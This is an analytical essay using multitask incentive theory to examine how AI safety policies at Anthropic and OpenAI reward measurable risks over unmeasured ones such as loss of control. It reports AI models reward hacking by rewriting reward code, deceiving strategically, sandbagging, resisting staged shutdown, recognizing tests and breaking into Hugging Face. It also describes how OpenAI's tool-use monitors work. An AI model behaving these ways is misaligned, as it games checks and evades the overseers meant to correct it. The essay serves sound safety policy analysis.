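*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid for scores to do the kind of drilling that Muller describes and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Earlier models could hardly represent the opponents' view because the worker in them usually had only one task.

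Holmström and Milgrom model a worker with several tasks that draw on the same attention. In the simplest version, how tiring the work is depends only on the total time spent, whichever tasks it goes to. They also assume that people will do some work without a bonus and don't mind dividing it as the employer wants.

Suppose a worker is happy to work 10 hours but finds each hour after that more unpleasant than the last. The employer can measure the hours spent on one task, *t*₁, but not the hours spent on the other, *t*₂. On fixed pay, the worker spends 5 hours on each, as the employer asks. If both tasks are essential, so that the work is worth √(*t*₁*t*₂), its value is √(5 × 5), or 5.

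The employer then offers a small bonus for each hour on the measured task, and the worker now puts in 12 hours. An hour on the other task is just as tiring but earns no bonus, so the worker spends all 12 on the measured task, and the value falls to √(12 × 0), or zero. An even smaller bonus would have added less time, but the worker would still have spent all of the first 10 hours on the measured task.

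(One set of numbers that produces this result is a bonus of 1 per hour and a cost to the worker of (*T* − 10)²/4 for *T* hours in total. The worker stops when the cost of a little more time, (*T* − 10)/2 per hour, equals the bonus, which happens at 12 hours.)

If the work is worth *t*₁ + *t*₂, the same bonus helps. The worker still abandons the unmeasured task, but the value rises from 10 to 12, or to 11 after subtracting 1 for the extra hours. So a bonus can draw all effort away from the unmeasured task without doing harm, as long as more of one task makes up for less of the other. In AI safety it often won't, because if a model could cause a catastrophe in two separate ways, perfect protection against one doesn't prevent the other. AI researchers have since proved a related result about systems that optimize for only some of the things people want.

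Holmström and Milgrom apply the model to home remodeling. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without some of this hard-to-measure effort, the best contract in the model pays a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. They suggest that this is why such bonuses are surprisingly rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify quality and check it.

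### When one task makes the other easier

The collapse to zero depends on the two tasks competing hour for hour, but Holmström and Milgrom also let them compete less, or even help each other. When the employer can't measure the second task at all, the best bonus for the first is

α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. *C*₁₂ measures how much harder each task gets as the worker does more of the other, and is negative if it gets easier. The worker's aversion to risk is *r*, and σ₁² is the variance of the noise in the measurement.

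The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator of the bonus formula is the value of another unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when luck has a large effect on the score, because the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk, but it never turns a positive bonus negative.

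Suppose an extra unit of measured work is worth 3, an extra unit of unmeasured work is worth 4, and luck plays no part.

| One more unit of measured work leads the worker to do | Best bonus per unit |
|---|---|
| Half a unit more of the unmeasured work | 5 |
| The same amount of it | 3 |
| Half a unit less | 1 |
| Three-quarters of a unit less | 0 |

If measured work displaces even more than this, the formula gives a negative bonus, so the employer should discourage work that is valuable in itself. But workers can usually lower their own scores without effort, so in practice the employer would pay no bonus.

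When measured work makes unmeasured work easier, the best bonus for the measured work is larger than that work's own value. For example, a teacher may find it easier to teach students to argue if they already read fluently, and in that case paying for reading scores improves both skills.

Much of the disagreement about checkable properties is over whether *C*₁₂ is positive or negative. Hendrycks and Woodside expect work on current models to make later problems easier, which would be a reason to reward it more than its direct benefits justify. Critics think it takes up scarce researchers who are also needed for those later problems, which would be a reason to reward it less. Each side could be right about different work. The formula also assumes that the worker does some unmeasured work without a bonus. If nobody at a company would work on loss of control without one, rewarding other safety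 work can't take people away from it.

An employer can also protect an unmeasured task by giving it to somebody else. Holmström and Milgrom find that the best arrangement puts the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with stronger bonuses in the first. An AI company could do this by setting targets for the team that tests refusals but not for the team that studies loss of control. This would work less well if both teams needed computing power from the same executive, because the executive could show the board results from only one of them.

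### Paying British family doctors

In 2004, the UK began paying family doctors extra for meeting quality targets, such as controlling the blood pressure of patients with diabetes. The payments came to roughly a quarter of their income. *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2011) examined whether doctors then neglected care that earned no reward.

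The researchers used records from 148 English practices with about 653,500 patients to follow 42 clinical activities, 23 that earned payments and 19 that didn't. Care had already been improving before the scheme began, so they projected the trend from the three years up to spring 2003 and compared it with what doctors did in the scheme's first three years.

In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than before. They then leveled off, though 14 were still above their projected levels in the third year. The unrewarded activities showed no overall change in their rate of improvement in the first year, but by the third year they were significantly below their projected levels.

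The two-task model predicts this pattern, but the effect was far milder than in the 12-hour example. Unrewarded care kept improving throughout the period, though by less than the researchers expected, and they called the harm small. Doctors presumably care about their patients even when a particular test isn't rewarded, and rewarded care can also help unrewarded care. For example, a patient who comes in for a rewarded blood pressure check can ask about a bad knee.

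The scheme covered the whole country, so the researchers had no comparison group of doctors outside it. Their conclusion assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the scheme, but performance on the rewarded activities also stopped improving after the first year, so improvement may have been slowing for other reasons. The study also couldn't include care that nobody records. Doctors had entered all 19 unrewarded activities in their computers, but these data wouldn't show whether they spent less time listening to patients.

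### Strengthening one side of a car

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, introduced a new crash test. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour with a quarter of its width, on the driver's side. Only three of the first 11 cars tested earned either of the top two ratings, "good" and "acceptable". By 2016, manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating.

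The institute then checked whether the front passenger had benefited too. It ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have rated "poor", and at the worst point its structure was pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's. Some manufacturers had visibly reinforced only one side. Other vehicles looked symmetrical but still protected the driver better.

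The institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner. This was reasonable because many cars carry a driver but no front passenger. The institute also hoped that manufacturers would eventually bring the passenger side up to the same standard, but many had not done so after four years.

Once the institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, ten of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a good rating. From 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's highest award.

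The SUVs are weaker evidence of displacement than they first appear. Nobody showed that manufacturers had weakened the passenger's side, or that they would have strengthened it if the driver's-side test had not existed. Passengers may only have missed an improvement that drivers got. The rating could still mislead buyers, who would naturally assume that "good" applied to both front seats.

Extending the test fixed the problem, and this was easy because engineers already knew what a passenger-side crash would look like and could stage one by moving the barrier. Even so, they had to extend the test separately for each seat. In 2022, the institute added a dummy in the back seat to an older frontal test, and only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating. Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to test, because nobody knows how to stage it convincingly.

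### What Anthropic's thresholds rewarded

Anthropic has given an unusually detailed account of how checkable safety rules affected its work. In September 2023, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It defined the second and third in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined, because models that would need them were still generations away.

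Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In the two-task model's terms, the bonus for the specified safeguards was very large, because the company wasn't supposed to release its next product without them.

The main result was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards, which includes these classifiers, for relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to make the classifiers more accurate, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own.

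Holden Karnofsky described his four problems of AI safety measurement before he joined Anthropic in January 2025. He had also worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and he later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He believes the company wouldn't have made its filters so hard to get around without something like the original version. Besides the research, engineers had to run the filters cheaply inside the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, and companies that sold access to the models had to use the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a shared goal.

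Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters deserved so much effort. He also thinks that building them taught Anthropic things that will help it defend against other kinds of misuse, and the two-task model recommends a larger bonus in that situation. But the rewarded work had problems too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its weapons filters that it hadn't noticed earlier.

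### What they distorted

The clearest example of displacement comes from Anthropic's own testing. Its original policy required a comprehensive round of capability tests every three months. According to the change history at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this schedule made teams put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months. It had recently finished one round three days late, and said that the delay had produced better evaluations.

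Karnofsky gives a more consequential example from security. To meet the third level, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a whole model unnoticed. He considers those limits a fairly good bet, but he worries that the company underinvested in ordinary security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attacks and don't add up to an impressive milestone.

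The policy also put pressure on the people who assessed risk. People at Anthropic generally understood the next level to require protection against government-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought they might well need that protection in about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it by then without pausing development or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have greatly damaged the company and, as he saw it, done little for the public. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgment as a result, but he says he felt strong pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities.

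This second problem differs from displacement because the bonus affects the measurement itself. Holmström and Milgrom's model allows for this too. If a worker can spend effort manipulating the score, the best bonus is smaller even when luck doesn't affect the score. Anthropic had tied very large consequences to a judgment that its own staff made.

Karnofsky's testimony has limits. He had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so he had a motive to dwell on the old version's faults, and he doesn't estimate how much ordinary security work the company missed. But he helped design the kind of policy he is criticizing, and he also reports its successes. The danger he describes is one that critics of checkable rules would expect, and he describes it from inside a company with a commercial interest in denying it.

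### Thresholds that nobody could locate

An if-then rule works only if someone can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic says its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it couldn't conclude from those tests that the risk was high, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be of little help to an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are already available.

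Anthropic had the same difficulty with research automation. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage, though the policy required one only for models above the threshold.

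Anthropic, like OpenAI, took precautions in both cases without waiting for proof that a model was dangerous. This undermined one purpose of the thresholds, which was to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear public signal of danger, but "we couldn't rule it out" is a weak argument for imposing costs on a whole industry.

### Version 3.0

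On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. It separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress, and promised a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified.

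Anthropic mainly defends the first change by arguing that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky adds that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He thinks the old requirements for future models were so far out of reach that they tempted people to gamble on approaches unlikely to work or to hope that the deadline wouldn't arrive.

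The Risk Reports give more attention to dangers that have no decisive test. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* devotes more than 60 pages to misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The company makes separate arguments about misalignment it knows of and severe misalignment it might have missed, and it lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A company would have less reason to write this down if it only had to check whether a model had crossed a threshold.

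The roadmap can still pull effort toward whatever is easy to score. One of its first goals was to build an internal system that could attack the weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public bounty program combined. Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. This is a real achievement, but it is in the area where the old policy had done best. Other goals, such as keeping central records of AI development and searching them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems, cover dangers that are harder to measure.

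### The loss of accountability

Under the old policy, an outsider could point to a threshold, a model that had crossed it and a missing safeguard, and say that Anthropic had broken its word. Under the new one, Anthropic can often go ahead with a risky model as long as it explains why. Karnofsky concedes that the text does little to ensure good explanations, and he relies on committed employees and on outsiders who compare one company's reports with another's. He knows that many people distrust AI companies and want firm commitments because vague ones leave room for motivated reasoning. He calls this concern fair up to a point, but thinks a firm commitment to the wrong thing can be worse.

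One reader of Karnofsky's explanation had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more saddened by his position on government regulation, which the reader saw as shirking responsibility. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading AI company to change a threshold or find some other way around it if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects these companies to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. But he wants them to honor thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

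His concern is reasonable, because an exception that seems harmless to the company may not be, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is. But the old commitments were also less firm than they looked. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from theft. That may well be correct, but a company that couldn't meet the standard in time would say the same thing.

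Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. Some of the revisions strengthen accountability. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also disclose every redaction in the public version. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether they led to good decisions.

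Anthropic has also twice changed its threshold for automated AI research, in April and July. It now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, or it expects them to, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition doesn't apply if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing. It says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

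On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Relying on expectations makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. But Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge the decision.

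The consequences are much milder than they would have been under the old kind of commitment. The company plans ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its development work and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It also recommends that any developer at this point make a strong argument that even its most trusted insiders couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

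Twenty days later, Anthropic announced the delay in training its next model and also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without committing to do so in advance. But Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and the next company to adopt such a policy may never pause.

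The policy has one firm requirement for this stage. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that outsiders would need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. But the day before the November filing, Anthropic said that its newest released model probably didn't cross it. The company has therefore met the threshold without naming a model that crosses it, so outsiders can't tell from its published documents whether the review is now compulsory.

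## Which dangers do current AI tests leave out?

If rewards pull effort toward what the tests cover, it matters what the tests leave out. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by sorting 194,955 benchmark questions by what they test. Their categories came from the EU code of practice, which lists thirteen capabilities and nine propensities that bear on the most serious risks. The capabilities include evading human oversight, and the propensities include *hallucination*, which means presenting false or unsupported information as fact.

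### Sorting the questions

Prandi and colleagues looked at the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google named in their public documents. They set aside tests of pure coding or mathematical skill and kept five of the rest. MMLU supplied 115,700 exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ supplied 58,492 questions about social bias. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning, and TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions. They also added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, to see whether a newer benchmark did better.

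A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions. To check its labels, experts labeled 597 of the questions themselves. The researchers compared the two sets using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities.

| What the questions test | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
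| Hallucination | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 | 0.9% |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | 15 | 0.1% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
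| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The last column averages over the six benchmarks so that MMLU doesn't outweigh the smaller ones. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can count under several headings. The abstract calls them shares of the questions relevant to the code, but the paper's counts match shares of all the questions. Prandi and colleagues conclude that developers may be "flying blind" as dangerous capabilities emerge.

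### Why the zeros show less than they seem to

Most of these benchmarks were designed to test general knowledge and reasoning, not to find dangerous capabilities. An exam question can hardly show whether a model could copy itself to another computer. To find out, a tester has to give the model a computer and see how far it gets.

The study also leaves out the specialized, often confidential tests that companies use to look for dangers, with organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge these tests but argue that they support the study's point, because they aren't part of any standardized public reporting. That is partly fair, but companies have published some of this work. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would keep publishing its findings on severe risks with each new frontier model, as it had for six earlier systems.

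The researchers' survey also listed SecureBio, a biological-risk test that both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but they left it out of their final six tests. The tiny number of questions about biological and similar threats therefore partly reflects which tests they picked. Tests of self-replication also existed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) discuss two published in 2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

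The labels are less reliable for rare categories than the kappa scores suggest. If only five questions in the whole collection concern autonomy, the experts' sample had just over a 1% chance of including any of them, so the experts could barely check how well the model recognized such questions. The model also labeled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing for hallucination, and the same number as testing whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. An academic exam is unlikely to contain so many tests of this tendency, so the model probably applied a group of labels mechanically.

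Errors like this mostly exaggerate how much the benchmarks cover. The model counted a wrong answer to an MMLU question as a hallucination, even if the question was about anatomy and the test-taker didn't know the answer. By the researchers' count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, but almost all of those are about hallucination or bias. Only 0.4% relate to loss of control. Of those 844 questions, 813 were counted because the model labeled them as tests of misalignment, and most of the 813 are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

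Prandi and colleagues do establish the narrower point that people who compare companies' models on the familiar public benchmarks will learn almost nothing about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on an OpenAI policy blueprint, likewise lists metrics for loss of control among the tools regulators would need that don't yet exist. Researchers can test for some of the behavior involved, but they have no shared test whose results would settle a dispute between a company and a regulator.

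### What OpenAI now looks for

In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how it meets its legal obligations. The framework sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people or evade their supervision.

| Tier | What the model can do by itself | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but below expert level | It can recognize a test if prompted, and subtly underperform if told to |
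| 2 | Match a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | It can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperform top experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI starts with automated tests of proxies for these abilities, then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to make the model misbehave and studies by outside organizations. It says that some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a new threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has.

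Evading oversight is therefore central to how OpenAI classifies models, though none of the 194,955 questions tested for it. But the tiers mostly describe what a model can do, often when somebody prompts or rewards it. Researchers can tell a model to hide a flaw in a program and count how often expert reviewers miss it. Other people can check the count because the researchers know where the flaw is. However, this test doesn't show whether the model would hide a flaw without being told to.

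OpenAI also monitors its models while they work, and it expanded this monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had mainly monitored internal use of its best models and their largest training runs, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a sufficiently capable model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

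If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Monitoring can catch misbehavior that nobody thought to stage in a test, but only if its detectors recognize the behavior.

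In September, OpenAI began a scheme for disclosing misalignment with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the safeguards for models the company uses internally. Anthropic now devotes a long section of its Risk Report to misaligned models, so neither company limits its safety work to questions like those in MMLU.

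### "Measurable" as a condition

OpenAI does, however, make measurability a formal condition for its closest attention to a danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took its current form that April, gives five conditions that a risk must meet:

1. It is *plausible*, meaning that somebody can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
2. It is *measurable*, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.
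3. It is *severe*, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. It is *net new*, meaning that people couldn't do the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
5. It is *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to undo it.

Three areas qualify as OpenAI's "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these capabilities for each major release and sets two thresholds for each category. A model that reaches the *High* threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development.

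Five other areas are "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds of this kind. For each, it lists a "potential response":

| Research category | Potential response |
|---|---|
| Carrying out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Find a way to test the model that overcomes it, or assume the highest plausible score |
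| Undermining safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand this behavior if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Autonomous replication | Make it a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Three of these responses are fairly substantial, but two of the three apply only once a model has reached a threshold for something else. The framework would not automatically stop the release of a model that could copy itself, resist shutdown and pay for its own computing, but scored below High on biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI would first have to decide that replication should be a tracked category.

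*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on GreaterWrong, points out a similar gap, since cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. At the High level, a model that speeds up AI research needs better protection against theft, but the framework doesn't specifically require OpenAI to show that the model won't act against the company.

OpenAI suggests several ways to make that case. It could show that the model can't act alone, that it applies human values in unfamiliar situations, that it reliably follows instructions, that supervisors would catch it, or that it has no access to anything it could use to cause harm. An outsider could check the last fairly easily by inspecting the model's permissions. Showing that a model will apply human values in new situations is much harder.

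### A filter or a queue

Critics can argue that the two groups filter out dangers nobody can measure well. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thinks that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is hopeless, especially for autonomous replication. The framework's history gives him some support. Its first version included a separate line of work for seeking out "unknown unknowns" and tracked replication as part of a category called model autonomy. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication to the research group because the company's account of how the harm would happen wasn't mature enough.

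Defenders can read the same list as candidates for later tracking. OpenAI says it is investing in better tests for these areas and that some could become tracked categories. It also has a practical reason to wait, because a company can't enforce a threshold if it can't tell where that threshold lies, as Anthropic found with biology and research automation. And the response to sandbagging could affect every test OpenAI runs, which is arguably more useful than giving sandbagging its own threshold.

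Measurability doesn't explain all of OpenAI's choices, though. Sandbagging isn't a catastrophe in itself but can hide other dangers, and OpenAI says it lists some research categories for that reason. Nuclear weapons are a research category partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. The fifth condition also excludes slow harms that people could reverse, even if researchers could measure them perfectly.

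Persuasion is an even clearer exception. OpenAI tracked it in the first version but removed it from both groups in 2025, saying that it didn't meet the criteria and often needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz objected strongly. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter. But researchers can measure persuasion better than most of these dangers. Uuk and colleagues cite a randomized trial of how well models persuade people. OpenAI therefore dropped a danger it could test, even though its research list still includes several it could hardly test.

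OpenAI's list of research categories should change over time, but it doesn't seem to have changed much by itself. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it needed to go beyond its current framework and would "evolve" the document. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and still linked to the framework from April 2025. After more than sixteen months, OpenAI was apparently still using a list on which all five areas were research categories. It also isn't clear who is working on them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

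OpenAI did pay more attention to some neglected dangers during this period, but it did so to satisfy the EU code and California law. It wrote tiers for loss of control into a document designed for that purpose. In the same document, it brought back persuasion as "harmful manipulation" because the code requires companies to assess it, although OpenAI says it is still at an early stage of working out how. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

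The other push came from a real break-in and a threshold OpenAI could measure. Once the company decided in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. So a test of hacking ability led to better protection against models that undermine safeguards, a danger for which OpenAI had no threshold. Defenders of checkable properties can fairly cite this. But OpenAI took these steps because Astra was very good at hacking, and a model skilled only at deceiving its supervisors might not have prompted any of them.

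### The evidence on loss of control

Regulators would find it hard to set such a threshold with the published evidence. In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

Three of the researchers independently judged each study on three points: whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold in real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A serious failure on any point made the evidence "speculative". If a study mostly raised less serious concerns, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the result. They reserved "highly" for studies that were sound on most points. These labels describe the quality and direction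 of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward used for training) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
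| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that works in training but not elsewhere) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |

Strategic deception has the best support. Uuk and colleagues considered how stricter judges might have scored the studies, and it was the only property that stayed weakly plausible. More generous judges might have called it highly plausible. But most of the experiments strongly prompted or guided the models toward deception, so they don't show how often a model would deceive without that encouragement.

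In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that became increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. A company probably wouldn't use such a sequence deliberately, though it might create something similar by accident.

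The evidence on replication is mixed because the two studies disagree, and neither had a model copy itself and survive without help against realistic obstacles. The evidence on situational awareness is even more contested. Models may recognize a public benchmark only because they memorized it during training. In the soundest of the 19 studies, models failed tests of awareness, but that result is probably out of date because Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, and Bengio and colleagues have since reported that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

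The choice of studies probably didn't make the overall evidence look weaker than it is. Uuk and colleagues prioritized influential work, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results. But their scoring is harsher. They label a study speculative if it has one serious flaw, so an alarming result from an artificial experiment can get the same label as a study that found nothing.

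No study in the review received the best score for whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think that score may be impossible to achieve responsibly for the most dangerous properties, much as it would be irresponsible to give a model a real chance to seize power. The self-preservation studies staged sudden crises, such as an imminent shutdown, and didn't test whether a model would patiently hide its abilities or gather resources. Researchers also tended to test each property separately, although a model that knows when people are watching could be much better at deceiving them. The review doesn't cover the gradual loss of control that could come from handing decisions to AI.

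Uuk and colleagues don't want regulators to take resources away from dangers with stronger evidence. But they also advise against demanding the same standard of evidence for every danger, because loss of control will tend to look less well supported than an equally serious danger with simpler causes. OpenAI's second condition applies a single standard of measurability to both kinds of danger.

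## Does a good score say anything about unmeasured dangers?

Gaps in AI tests would matter less if a good score on the dangers they measure were also a good sign about the others. Managers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, once read a safety score this way. In July 2004, they told a visiting executive that the site had its "best ever" injury rate. On March 23, 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured another 180.

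### The injury rate at Texas City

The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. Most of these injuries come from accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes. Explosions come from overfilled vessels, corroded pipes and failed alarms, and engineers call the work of preventing them *process safety*. Getting everyone to wear a seat belt lowers the injury rate but doesn't make an explosion less likely.

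The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators restarting part of the refinery had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed about 8 feet because its gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. Liquid then shot out of an old vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling truck probably ignited. The 15 people who died were contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed nearby.

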